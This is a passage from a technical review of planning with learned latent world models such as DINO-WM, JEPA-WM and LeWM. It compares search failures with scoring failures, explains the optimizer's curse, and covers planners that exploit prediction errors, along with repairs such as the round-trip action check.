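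The errors come from the predictor, not from the encoder or the distance measure, and the planner then selects for them. Jia and colleagues compared the costs of successful and failed plans they had executed. When they computed the costs from the frames the simulator reached, the successful plan had the lower cost in 94% of pairs. When they used the model's predictions of those frames, the figure was 54%, barely better than chance.

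Even a weak search runs into these errors. CEM normally makes 4,500 queries per plan on Metaworld. When Jia and colleagues cut this to 450 on 28 development tasks, CEM solved 9 tasks instead of 13 with DINO-WM and 8 instead of 11 with JEPA-WM. None of the failures were search failures, because CEM still found plans that scored better under the model than a working plan.

The Robocasa result is weaker evidence than it looks in the table. In most of the tasks the object barely has to move, and a robot that keeps still solves 69 of the 90. The tasks mainly test whether the hand gets to the right place.

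The type of failure can also change within a task. When Jia and colleagues moved the Push-T goals from 30 to 60 steps away, scoring failures rose from 3 of DINO-WM's 20 failures to 13 of 25. With JEPA-WM, 18 of 19 failures at 60 steps were still search failures. Prediction errors build up over longer plans, which fits the rise in DINO-WM's scoring failures, and JEPA-WM is apparently the more accurate model.

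### Making only the model worse

Push-T and Metaworld differ in many ways, so the results might reflect the tasks and not the accuracy of the models. Jia and colleagues tested this by rounding the weights of the Push-T predictors to 6, 5, 4 or 3 bits each, while keeping the encoder, cost function, planner and tasks the same. The table gives the results on 32 development tasks (31 for JEPA-WM at full precision).

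| Precision | DINO-WM: CEM successes | DINO-WM: scoring failures | JEPA-WM: CEM successes | JEPA-WM: scoring failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 23 | 2 of 9 | 25 | 2 of 6 |
| 6 bits | 17 | 12 of 15 | 29 | 0 of 3 |
| 5 bits | 11 | 19 of 21 | 24 | 3 of 8 |
| 4 bits | 0 | 29 of 32 | 21 | 8 of 11 |
| 3 bits | 0 | 32 of 32 | 0 | 32 of 32 |

Most failures became scoring failures when DINO-WM was rounded to 6 bits or fewer and JEPA-WM to 4 bits or fewer. DINO-WM showed the same pattern when the test was repeated on 96 new episodes. Between full precision and 5 bits, its scoring failures rose from 12 to 53 and its search failures fell from 29 to 19.

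At 3 bits, CEM's best plan scores better than the recorded solution in every task, yet CEM solves none of them. The search is the same as before, and it beats the recorded solution only because the model now scores that solution so badly. The known-solution test can therefore reveal a large gap to the minimum score, but a planner that passes it may still be far from that minimum.

### Four times as many candidates

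Jia and colleagues also ran CEM with 1,200 candidates per round instead of 300. The table shows the median cost of the lowest-cost candidate in the last round, while the successes are for the plan that CEM returns, which is the last mean.

| Task and model | Predicted cost | True cost | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, DINO-WM | 0.067 → 0.059 | 0.170 → 0.126 | 62 → 70 of 96 |
| Push-T, JEPA-WM | 0.081 → 0.072 | 0.112 → 0.109 | 68 → 70 of 96 |
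| Metaworld, DINO-WM | 0.317 → 0.308 | 0.628 → 0.667 | 45 → 43 of 112 |
| Metaworld, JEPA-WM | 0.345 → 0.335 | 0.664 → 0.664 | 27 → 34 of 112 |

With either model, a search four times larger found a lower predicted cost than the standard search in 108 of 112 Metaworld tasks. The standard search therefore stops short of the minimum there too, even though it beats the recorded solution. But the median predicted cost fell by only about 3%, and by 11 to 12% on Push-T, so the larger search did not find a much lower minimum in most tasks.

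Only one of the four changes in success is clearly more than noise. With DINO-WM on Push-T, three runs of the standard search with different random numbers gave 61, 62 and 63 successes, so 70 is a real gain. Three such runs with JEPA-WM gave 61, 66 and 68, so 70 could be noise. The rise from 27 to 34 on Metaworld could also be chance, and in 9 of the 15 newly solved tasks the hand or the object ended within half a centimetre of the success threshold.

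Before measuring the true costs, Jia and colleagues predicted how a larger search would change them. Where failures come from the search, the tasks in which a larger search lowers the predicted cost most should also show the largest falls in true cost. Where failures come from scoring, the two changes should be unrelated. As predicted, the rank correlations between the two changes were higher on Push-T (0.51 for DINO-WM and 0.24 for JEPA-WM) than on Metaworld (−0.10 and −0.02). The difference between Push-T and Metaworld is clear for DINO-WM but could be chance for JEPA-WM.

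The labels were much worse at predicting which individual failures a larger search would repair. Across both models on Push-T, the larger search repaired 16 of 52 search failures and 3 of 10 scoring failures, about the same rate, and it failed 9 tasks that the smaller search had solved. Many of the repairs probably came from new random numbers that led the search to another valley by chance. The 100 demonstration plans had repaired 30 of the same 52 search failures with a small fraction of the computation.

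### Planning with the true dynamics

Gao, Han and colleagues separated the search from the model in another way, by replacing LeWM's learned predictor with the simulator. They kept LeWM's encoder, the distance to the goal latent and CEM's budget of 9,000 queries. The simulator carried out the actions in each candidate plan, and the encoder converted the resulting frame into a latent. The predicted cost therefore equals the true cost.

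This also nearly solves the problem of the unknown minimum. A plan that ends exactly in the goal scene has a cost of zero, which no plan can beat. So if one plan can reach the goal, the cost of the plan the planner chooses is its optimality gap.

| Task | Learned predictor | True dynamics | Failed episodes with true dynamics | Of these, no working candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 87.7% | 85.5% | 87 of 600 | 86 |
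| Cube | 66.2% | 76.8% | 139 of 600 | 127 |

The last column counts episodes in which neither of the two logged CEM populations contained a candidate that reached the goal. A bad first plan may have already moved the goal out of reach by the second decision, so some of these episodes could reflect one failed search rather than two. When a population did contain working candidates, the cost function ranked one of them first in at least 95.6% of cases. The finite-query bound describes the worst case of this kind of failure and applies even with a perfect model.

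A perfect predictor did not improve results on Two-Room. The 2.2-point drop is about one standard error, so it is probably chance. On Cube, the perfect predictor removed a little under a third of the failures, and those were presumably due to prediction errors.

Gao, Han and colleagues also kept the learned predictor and started CEM from a recorded plan for a similar situation. This raised success to 98.2% on Two-Room and 88.3% on Cube, well above the results with the true dynamics, but lowered it from 83.2% to 64.8% on Reacher. When they instead doubled the rounds from 30 to 60 on the Two-Room and Cube cases they tested, CEM still fell short of their own method, which combines such starting plans with a second learned score.

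The experiment covers two tasks, one cost function and, with the true dynamics, one budget. Gao, Han and colleagues left out Push-T because its simulator did not correctly restore contacts between the pusher and the block. When they changed the physics to avoid this, success with the ordinary learned model fell from 94% to 30% in the case they tested. The result therefore doesn't cover tasks where contact matters as much as it does in Push-T.

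### Putting a floor under the predicted cost

Gao, Han and colleagues point out that their bound holds only for planners that learn about the cost through queries. A method that has the cost's formula could find the solution directly from it. A planner using a world model has that formula, because it has all the network's weights.

Branch-and-bound uses the network's weights to rule out whole regions of plans without trying the plans in them. *BaB-ND* (2024) applies this method to planning with neural dynamics models, which are networks that predict the next state from the current state and an action. It combines the model calls and the objective for all steps into one function $f(u)$ of the plan $u$, and minimizes $f$ over the box of allowed plans.

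In an invented example, sampling in the whole box has found a plan with a cost of 0.33. The method splits the box in two and computes a lower bound on the cost of the plans in each half, getting 0.05 and 0.40. The half with a bound of 0.40 can't contain a plan better than 0.33, so the method discards it. It splits the other half again, gets bounds of 0.25 and 0.36, and discards the part with 0.36. The lowest cost of any plan must now be between 0.25 and 0.33, so the optimality gap is at most 0.08, a guarantee that no known solution can provide by itself.

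The floor for each box comes from replacing the network's units with straight lines. Many networks consist of units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a unit's input $x$ lies between −1 and 3 for every plan in the box, its output never exceeds the line $0.75(x+1)$. Replacing every unit with such lines, above or below as needed, gives a linear function of the plan that is never higher than the real cost in the box. The floor is the minimum of this function, which is easy to find because it lies at a corner of the box. The floor is loose at first because the lines only approximate the units. At an input of 0, for example, the line gives 0.75 but the unit outputs 0. Splitting the box tightens the floor by narrowing the range of each unit's input, and a unit whose input is always positive or always negative is exactly linear.

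Halving the range of each of 50 numbers once produces about 10<sup>15</sup> boxes, so the method is practical only if it can rule out nearly all of them early, by discarding large regions before dividing them further. Loose lower bounds on the cost within a region prevent this, and the bounds get looser with each predictor call. *BaB-ND* names the long horizon, the complex cost function and the recursive use of the network as the main obstacles. It aims to find high-quality plans, and it estimates the lower bounds. These estimates can direct the search to promising regions, but they can prove a plan optimal only if they never exceed the true minimum cost in each region.

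### Models with an exact solution

For some models the optimum takes almost no computation. Suppose the predictor is linear, $\hat z_{t+1} = A \hat z_t + B a_t$. The encoder can still be an arbitrarily complicated network, because it runs before the search starts. After $H$ predictor calls the final latent is

$$\hat z_H = A^H z_0 + G a, \qquad G = \left[A^{H-1}B,\; \dots,\; AB,\; B\right],$$

where $a$ is the whole plan. Let $d = z_g - A^H z_0$ be the distance still to cover if the robot does nothing, and add a small penalty $\rho$ on large actions. The cost is $\lVert G a - d \rVert^2 + \rho \lVert a \rVert^2$, a single bowl with one lowest point. Setting its slope to zero gives

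$$\left(G^{\top} G + \rho I\right) a^{*} = G^{\top} d.$$

Finding the best plan of 50 numbers means solving 50 linear equations. With LeWM's sizes, 192 numbers per latent and 10 action numbers per call, building and solving this system takes roughly two million multiplications, probably fewer than a single query to LeWM. The optimality gap is zero apart from rounding. If the actions also have limits, there is no such formula, but the problem is still convex, so standard solvers can find the global minimum to any required precision and prove that it is the minimum.

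In Push-T, the pusher follows its commands through a fixed linear response, so its final position is a linear function of the 60 numbers in the plan. Jia and colleagues used this to solve for the pusher's end position exactly and let CEM search the remaining 58 dimensions. The number of plans that put both pusher and block in place rose from 62 to 75 of 96 with DINO-WM and from 68 to 80 with JEPA-WM. Counting only the block's position, successes fell from 79 to 75 with DINO-WM and stayed at 80 with JEPA-WM. The exact solution covered only the pusher, and the block moves only on contact.

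Contact is also why designers can't make the whole model linear. In a linear model, an action changes the next latent by $B a_t$, whatever the current latent is. But a push to the left moves the block if the pusher is touching its right side and doesn't move it if the pusher is elsewhere, so a linear predictor will get one of these cases wrong. The search on such a model would find the plan with the best score, and any failures would come from errors in the scores.

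Planners are therefore not always weak optimizers. The large gaps on Push-T, Wall and Two-Room arise because the cost surfaces have many local minima and the search can learn about them only through a limited number of queries. Controllers that use linear models with quadratic costs avoid these problems and already find the least-cost plan by their own score, as the planner in Russell's argument does. They are harmless in his sense because they choose among a narrow set of actions, such as valve settings, not because they optimize weakly.

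## What a stronger search does to the real outcome

A lower predicted cost helps the robot only if the true cost also falls. The fourfold search of Jia and colleagues lowered the predicted cost on nearly every Metaworld task but did not clearly improve success. Part of the explanation is statistical and applies whenever someone picks the best-looking of many options.

### The optimizer's curse

In decision analysis, analysts estimate the value of several alternatives and choose the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that the chosen alternative tends to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is right on average, because an overestimated alternative is more likely to be chosen. Suppose three alternatives are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of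 the three estimates averages 0.85, so the analyst overestimates the chosen alternative by 0.85 on average.

The disappointment shrinks when the alternatives differ more in true value. Smith and Winkler (2007) give corrected figures from their simulation of three alternatives with evenly spaced true values. When neighbouring values are one standard deviation of the error apart, the best alternative is chosen 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. When they are three standard deviations apart, it is chosen 98% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.07.

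For a planner, write the predicted cost of candidate $j$ as its true cost plus an error $\epsilon_j$, which is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. Let $m$ be the largest of the $N$ values $-\epsilon_j$, the most favourable error in the batch. For any $t > 0$,

$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[m]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[e^{tm}\right] \;\le\; \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-t\epsilon_j}\right] \;=\; N e^{t^2 s^2/2}.$$

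The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second holds because the largest of $N$ positive numbers is at most their sum. Taking logarithms gives $\mathbb{E}[m] \le \ln N / t + t s^2/2$. The right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2 \ln N}/s$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[m] \le s\sqrt{2 \ln N}.$$

On average, the chosen plan looks better than it is by at most $4.3s$ for 9,000 candidates and $4.6s$ for 36,000, because its error can't be more favourable than the most favourable error among the candidates. If the errors are independent and all the true costs are equal, the actual averages are about $3.8s$ and $4.2s$.

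This effect alone makes the forecast too optimistic but doesn't make the plan worse, as in the puck example. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment that pulls each estimate towards what the analyst expected beforehand. For the puck, this would halve every predicted improvement. The forecast would then be right on average, but the candidates would stay in the same order, so the planner would choose the same push.

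A stronger search can make the real outcome worse when the model predicts some plans less reliably than others. Suppose half the candidate plans are familiar, with a true cost of 0 and prediction errors with a standard deviation of 1, and half are unfamiliar, with a true cost of 2 and errors with a standard deviation of 3. (The zero point is arbitrary, so costs can be negative.) With one candidate of each kind, the unfamiliar plan has the lower predicted cost 26% of the time, and the chosen plan's true cost averages about 0.5. With 9,000 candidates, the lowest predicted cost is about −3.6 among the familiar plans and about −9 among the unfamiliar ones. The planner then almost always picks an unfamiliar plan, at a true cost of 2, even though the model's errors average zero for both kinds.

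### Searching towards the errors

The bound assumes that the planner fixes its candidates before it sees any prediction. CEM and MPPI choose each batch using the predicted costs of the previous one. Similar plans tend to have similar errors because they pass through the same network in nearly the same way. If a plan is among the elites because the model underestimates its cost, the model probably underestimates the costs of similar plans too, and the refitted proposal draws more of them. The predicted costs in the next batch are therefore too low on average even before the planner selects from it.

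Suppose that every plan has the same true cost, and that the error is linear in the plan's 50 numbers. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the error across the first proposal, the best of 9,000 random plans looks about $3.8s$ better than it is. CEM with 30 rounds of 300 candidates and 30 elites follows the slope of the error. By the calculation in the section on sampling planners, it moves each number about five of the original standard deviations, so the final plan looks about $35s$ better than it is. Real errors don't keep growing in one direction forever, and limits on the actions would stop the search earlier, but an adaptive search can find much larger errors with the same number of queries.

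Errors in the predicted cost also have more influence as the search approaches a good plan. At a minimum of the true cost, the slope of the true cost is zero but the slope of the error usually isn't, so the predicted cost keeps falling in some direction in which the true cost rises. This does little harm if the predicted cost soon levels off, but a lot if the slope leads to a region where the model is badly wrong.

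### Losing plans that worked

Tian and colleagues measured how the real outcome changes during a single search. After every CEM round, they executed the current plan from the same starting state, without replanning. They used the released DINO-WM on 148 Wall problems and LeWM on 200 problems each in Cube and TwoRoom.

On Wall, success rose to 0.56 after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost kept falling over the first 30 rounds, but the median true cost rose after round 11. Success fell much less on the other two tasks, from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom.

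To see why, they executed 50 candidates from one round and compared their predicted and true costs. On Wall at round 10, on average 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. At round 20, only 44% did, so more than half of what CEM was selecting for was model error.

Tian and colleagues consider the problems that a planner's plan solves after some round, and define the planner's adversarial rate as the share of these that its final plan fails. They measured the rate for thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. The last two columns of the table show how often the final plan succeeds with the ordinary planner and with a repair called the round-trip check.

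| Model and task | Planner | Solved at some round | Failed at the end | Adversarial rate | Final success | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 122 | 64 | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWM, Reacher | CEM | 137 | 64 | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 110 | 35 | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 151 | 25 | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
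| LeWM, Cube | CEM | 152 | 25 | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 104 | 15 | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LeWM, Push-T | CEM | 178 | 15 | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | CEM | 165 | 12 | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | MPPI | 185 | 13 | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| JEPA-WM, Push-T | CEM | 48 | 3 | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM, Push-T | CEM | 46 | 0 | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 50 | 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

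Seven combinations of model, planner and task lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and six lost at most 8%. Losses for the same model and planner varied widely between tasks. LeWM with CEM lost 47% on Reacher but only 8% on Push-T, and DINO-WM with CEM lost 52% on Wall but none on PointMaze.

The adversarial rate overstates how many problems a better stopping rule could recover. On Wall, CEM solved 122 of the 148 problems at some round, but only about 83 at its best single round, round 11. Stopping every search there would have saved about 25 problems, not the 64 that the adversarial rate counts. The losses are still more than random variation between rounds, because the failing plan had the lower predicted cost in every case where Tian and colleagues could compare it with the working one (61 on Wall and 21 on Cube).

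Using the extra queries for wider rounds instead of more rounds avoided the further decline on Wall. With 900 candidates per round instead of 300, CEM's success rate was 0.45 on Wall, 0.59 on Cube and 0.76 on TwoRoom, but none of these was a significant gain.

### Bad plans with ordinary predictions

One defence is to reject plans that look suspicious. Tian and colleagues tested several suspicion scores on problems that CEM had solved at an earlier round. They measured each score by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen failing plan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen working one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and the maximum is 1.

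| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted end to the nearest training frame | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest single action | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The scores computed from the prediction are nearly useless because the search selects plans whose predicted ending looks like the goal, and the goal is an ordinary scene. On Wall, all but one of the adversarial plans had a predicted ending as close to the training data as a real frame would be.

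On Wall, some adversarial plans use unusually large actions. Clipping every action to the training range lowered the adversarial rate there from 52% to 37% and raised final success to 0.52. On Cube, only 3% of the actions were outside the range before clipping, and clipping left the adversarial rate at 16%. Each action in these plans is ordinary, but the model mispredicts the outcome of the sequence.

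### Reading the actions back

A plan contains its actions, so we can check whether the predicted states fit them. Tian and colleagues trained a small network $g$ on recorded data to infer the action taken between two consecutive latents. The models they studied predict one latent per block of five actions, and many blocks connect the same two latents. If a point moves 10 cm in five steps, for example, its start and end positions give the total movement but not the individual steps. The network therefore estimates only $b_t$, the sum of the actions in block $t$. On TwoRoom, it predicted this sum almost perfectly, while a network trained to recover the five separate actions did no better than guessing their average.

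For a plan of $H$ blocks, the mismatch between the planned sums and the sums inferred from the predicted latents is

$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \left\lVert g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - b_t \right\rVert^2.$$

The planner then minimizes

$$C(a) + \beta\, \frac{\sigma_C}{\sigma_r}\, r(a)$$

instead of $C(a)$, where $\sigma_C$ and $\sigma_r$ are the standard deviations of the cost and the mismatch in the current batch, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty doesn't have to identify every bad plan. It only has to be larger for an adversarial plan than for the best working one, by more than the model's mistaken preference for the former.

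With this check, CEM's final success rose from 0.39 to 0.76 on Wall and from 0.64 to 0.79 on Cube. Its adversarial rate on Wall fell from 52% to 10%, and planning took at most 3.1% longer. Stopping the ordinary search at its best round gave 0.56 on Wall, and penalizing disagreement among five versions of the model gave 0.61. Checking individual actions instead of their sum gave 0.64.

The check brought no significant gain to the six planners that lost few problems, and five of the six scored lower with it. A longer search may also make the check less effective. With 60 rounds instead of 30, success with the check fell from 0.76 to 0.65 on Wall, although it held up on Cube and TwoRoom. With the check, the planner is searching against two networks, and a plan that exploits errors in both would pass.

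### The mislabelled positions

The worst losses in the table come partly from a mistake in the training data. DINO-WM receives the agent's stored position as well as the image. In the images of the released Wall data, each unit of action shifts the agent by two units, but the stored positions record a shift of only one. The model learned both rates, so it predicts only half the real change in position. Adversarial plans exploit this discrepancy with actions that are too large.

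Tian and colleagues corrected the position labels and trained the released model a little further on them. CEM's final success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.82, and the adversarial rate fell to 5%. In a smaller test, the same extra training on the uncorrected labels gave a success rate of only 0.42, so the improvement came from correcting the labels.

The drop on Wall is therefore a poor estimate of what a longer search does to a model trained on clean data. Cube and Reacher are better evidence. Tian and colleagues report no such mistake there, and LeWM still lost 16% of its solved problems on Cube and 47% on Reacher. Validation loss, the model's error on held-out recordings, can miss this kind of mistake. It was normal on Wall because the held-out recordings contain the same mistake.

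### Ranking as the search narrows

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, measured how well the predicted cost ranks plans at different stages of a CEM search. They computed the rank correlation between the predicted cost and the real distance to the goal (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones). For LeWM on Push-T, the correlation fell from 0.40 in the first round to 0.23 in round 15 and 0.04 among the final elites.

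The fall happens partly because the search favors errors, but also because the surviving plans are more alike. Suppose the encoder stretches real distances by a factor between $\mu$ and $L$, and the predicted final latent is off by at most $\delta$. Wang and colleagues show that the predicted cost always ranks plan $i$ ahead of a worse plan $j$ when their real costs satisfy $\mu c_j > L c_i + 2\delta$. With $\mu = L = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the model is guaranteed to order plans with costs of 0.5 and 0.9 correctly, but not plans with costs of 0.05 and 0.10.

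A planner can get good results even when the correlation is near zero in the final round, because the early rounds decide which region the search ends in and the last rounds choose among similar plans. Wang and colleagues also trained a version of LeWM to infer actions from latents. This raised the correlation in the first round to 0.54 but left it near zero in the final one. After the same short training, this version solved 93% of Push-T tasks, compared with 49% for the original LeWM.

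Prediction errors cause much of the misranking of plans. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) took 300 final-round candidates for each starting state and ranked them twice, once using the latent that LeWM predicted and once using the latent of the frame that the simulator reached. The two top-30 lists shared between 2.6 and 4.1 plans on average, depending on the task, compared with 3 expected by chance. Using the simulator's frames raised the rank correlation with physical error from 0.46 to 0.98 on Reacher and from 0.19 to 0.63 on Push-T. It helped little on Cube, where the distance between latents is itself a poor guide to physical error.

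### When a wider search pays

Zhang and Li compared a small search, with 5 rounds of 64 candidates, to the released one, with 30 rounds of 300. They ran 144 episodes per task and, in each episode with a single plan, executed every candidate from the final round. The table gives success rates in percent for JEPA-WM. The last three columns show how often at least one final candidate works, how often the one with the lowest predicted cost works, and how often a random one works.

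| Task | Search | With replanning | One plan | Any works | Top-scored | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | small | 89.6 | 61.8 | 90.3 | 56.2 | 34.0 |
| PointMaze | released | 91.0 | 77.1 | 91.7 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| Push-T | small | 36.1 | 12.5 | 26.4 | 18.1 | 1.8 |
| Push-T | released | 68.1 | 67.4 | 68.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Wall | small | 54.9 | 27.1 | 36.1 | 29.9 | 3.9 |
| Wall | released | 87.5 | 73.6 | 84.0 | 74.3 | 71.7 |

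The larger search helped on every task, and most on Push-T, where the success rate of a single plan rose from 12.5% to 67.4%. DINO-WM showed the same pattern. On Push-T and Wall, the small search rarely found a working plan, so there were few to select by score.

After the larger search, the predicted cost is almost useless for choosing among the finalists, because the search has already used most of the information the cost contains. On PointMaze, the finalist with the lowest predicted cost worked in 75.7% of episodes and a random finalist in 76.9%, although at least one finalist worked in 91.7%. In 14 to 86 of the 144 episodes, depending on the model and task, some finalists worked and others failed, and even there choosing by predicted cost was hardly better than chance.

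Zhang and Li also measured the regret of the top-scored candidate, which is how much its true cost exceeds that of the best candidate in the set. They scaled it so that a random pick scores 1 and the best pick 0. On PointMaze, JEPA-WM's regret was 0.39 among the small search's first candidates and 0.61 among its last. Scoring the observations that the candidates actually reached, rather than the predicted ones, cut the 0.61 to 0.06, so the error came mainly from the predictor. On Push-T, the same change only cut regret from 0.58 to 0.53, which points to the latent distance instead.

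Zhang and Li trained one new scorer for PointMaze and one for Push-T. Both ranked fixed sets of candidates better than the original cost did, but neither raised the success rate.

On Wall, DINO-WM's success rate rose from 16.0% to 64.6% with Zhang and Li's larger search, whereas Tian and colleagues found that success peaked after 3,300 queries. Both results could hold, because Zhang and Li tested only two budgets, the smaller of which was 320 queries, and success could have peaked and started to fall between them. Zhang and Li also used a DINO-WM checkpoint from the JEPA-WM release and different start and goal positions. The two studies agree on Push-T, where the search helps a lot and continuing it for 30 rounds barely reduces success.

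### What replanning repairs

Replanning limits the damage from a bad plan. In the table above, it raised the released search's success rate by 14 percentage points on PointMaze and on Wall, but by less than one point on Push-T. A plausible reason, which Zhang and Li didn't test, is that a ball that rolls the wrong way can still turn around, whereas a block the pusher has knocked askew may be too far off to correct in the remaining steps.

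Replanning with the small search also solved more PointMaze episodes than one large search, 89.6% against 77.1%, with about a fifth of the queries. On Push-T the large search solved more, 67.4% against 36.1%. In a separate Push-T run where both used the same total number of queries, a single plan solved 70 of 144 episodes and replanning solved 52.

Tian and colleagues found the same kind of repair on Wall. The released replanning procedure, which stops each search after 10 rounds, raised CEM's success from 0.39 to 0.88. The plans start to get worse just after the tenth round. Adding the round-trip check made almost no further difference on Wall, but on Cube it raised the replanning procedure's success from 0.70 to 0.81.

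A planner that replans can therefore succeed often even when it chooses plans poorly. On PointMaze, JEPA-WM succeeded in about 90% of episodes with both the small and the large search budget. With the small budget, selecting plans by score missed more than a third of the working plans available, and with the large budget it was no better than selecting at random.

Replanning is supposed to correct the search with fresh observations, but it can also lengthen it. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* that a planner which starts each search from the previous solution in effect optimizes each action for many more rounds. The errors then have more time to accumulate.

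### Stronger optimizers

Several years before the experiments on latent world models, Boney and colleagues described planning as an attack on the planner's own model, and they expected more efficient optimizers to suffer more from it. In one test, a gradient planner had to raise the output of a simulated chemical reactor by adjusting three valves. It proposed abrupt valve changes that looked fine in the model but drove the reactor's actual pressure above its 300 kPa limit.

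On a simulated running cheetah, planning with Adam drove the simulator into unstable states and failed completely, while CEM reached an average return of 10,955. Boney and colleagues then added a penalty for actions and states unlike those in the training data. With the penalty, Adam's return rose to 12,796 and CEM's to 12,967, so Adam, the stronger optimizer, did about as well as CEM. On a simple cart-and-pole task, the model was accurate enough that neither optimizer exploited its errors.

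Sampling planners also move away from the training data. In one Push-T search from *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026), CEM lowered the predicted cost from 4.75, the value for the expert's actions, to 4.40, while its largest action grew to 2.32 times the expert's largest.

In a more recent test, a stronger optimizer caused almost no extra exploitation. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) tests a planner on a simulated point robot that must reach goals without entering hazard zones. The planner starts from its own previous plan or the plan from a small MPPI search, whichever scores better. It then replaces the model with a linear approximation around the current plan and solves the resulting convex problem exactly. If the solution also improves the plan under the full model, the planner adopts it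 and repeats the process, up to 40 times.

Younger compared each plan's predicted return with the robot's actual return. Every planner's predictions were too high, by 2.05 to 2.19 for plans of 10 steps and by 2.41 to 2.56 for plans of 30 steps. The overestimate for the planner with the sampled start was within the range of CEM and MPPI at 10 and 20 steps and 0.02 above it at 30, a difference that could easily be chance. All the planners use the same learned estimate of later rewards, which is designed to favour the better outcomes in the data, and this probably accounts for most of the shared overestimate. An error that is the same for every plan doesn't change which plan the planner chooses.

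The extra strength is hard to quantify. The planner is guaranteed to score at least as well as the small search it starts from, but this guarantee doesn't extend to the larger CEM and MPPI searches, which drew 128 times as many samples to use the same computing time. Its main advantage is that it often reaches a plan that no small change can improve. On the easier task with 10-step plans, it did so in 97% of decisions with no safety margin around the hazards and 58% with the widest margin.

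The conditions were also mild. Each action has only two numbers, and the robot replans after every step. Younger's result is therefore evidence that a planner can optimize well in a small search space without exposing many model errors. It is weak evidence about the cheetah, whose many joints give the search more directions in which the model may be wrong.

### Weak against the optimum, strong against the model

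On Wall, CEM's search is too weak in some cases and too strong in others. In most of the failures that Jia and colleagues examined, it missed the path through the door, which was a much better plan by CEM's own score. In the experiment of Tian and colleagues, CEM replaced working plans with failing ones because the failing ones scored better.

An invented example shows how success can fall and then rise as the search gets stronger. A clumsy plan that works has a predicted cost of 0.20. A similar plan that exploits an error in the model has a predicted cost of 0.05 but fails. The clean path through the door has a predicted cost of 0.01, but it lies in a narrow low-cost region far from the other two. A short search returns the clumsy plan and succeeds, while a longer one moves on to the similar plan and fails. Only a search that also covers the distant region finds the clean path.

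Nobody knows whether a perfect search of the real models would end at a clean path or at another adversarial plan with an even lower predicted cost. An adversarial plan seems more likely on Metaworld, where CEM found failing plans that already scored better than the recorded solution. Errors are much easier to find than the exact minimum, which is one particular plan among a vast number, because any plan that the model overrates enough will do. On Metaworld, 450 queries were enough to find one.

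## Which limits on the search are being removed

Planners in learned world models fall short of the best plan under their own objective. They can query the model only a limited number of times per decision, their predictions stop after a few dozen steps, long plans contain too many numbers to search well, and the search gets stuck in poor local minima. Researchers have made progress on each of these limits, and some have replaced most of the search with a network trained in advance.

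### Faster models

LeWM's 48-fold speed advantage over DINO-WM depends on the planner. When Fu and Ning timed both models on Push-T, LeWM planned about 47 times faster with MPPI but only 17 times faster with CEM.

A planner gains little by spending the saved time on more random plans. Drawing 48 times as many independent samples adds 5.6 bits of optimization. On the worst-case cost function of Gao and colleagues, which is flat except for a small target, the extra samples would raise the highest possible success rate for a plan of 50 numbers from about 5 × 10<sup>−17</sup> to about 2 × 10<sup>−15</sup>.

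The measured gains from extra queries are also small for adaptive search, even though it should make better use of them. In *Latent Geometry Beyond Search*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2026) ran CEM on LeWM with 12 combinations of candidate and round counts, from 60 to 30,000 rollouts per plan. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with the usual budget and with the best of the 12 settings.

| Task | 9,000 rollouts | Best setting |
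|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 84.0 | 86 |
| Cube | 67.0 | 68 |
| Reacher | 70.3 | 76 |
| Push-T | 82.5 | 90 |

Picking the best of 12 results also slightly inflates the last column. Most of the remaining failures on the first three tasks must have a cause other than the number of queries, such as errors in the score or the 25 steps that CEM executes before it sees a new image.

### Goals beyond the last predicted step

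Most tests place the goal about as far away as the planner can predict. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* moves the goal further away but still predicts only five steps ahead. At points along expert demonstrations in Metaworld, the paper scores the expert's next five steps and 100 random alternatives by how close each predicted path comes to a later frame of the demonstration. It calls the score reliable if the expert's actions beat at least 90% of the alternatives on average.

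With five-step predictions, the score was reliable only for targets five to ten steps ahead, depending on the image encoder, while the tasks take 16 to 53 steps. A predictor 81 times larger did not extend this range. Even when the experimenters used the simulator as a perfect predictor and scored plans by the true positions of the hand and the objects, success fell from 92% for targets five steps ahead to 41% for targets twenty steps ahead. The learned model reached 40% at twenty steps.

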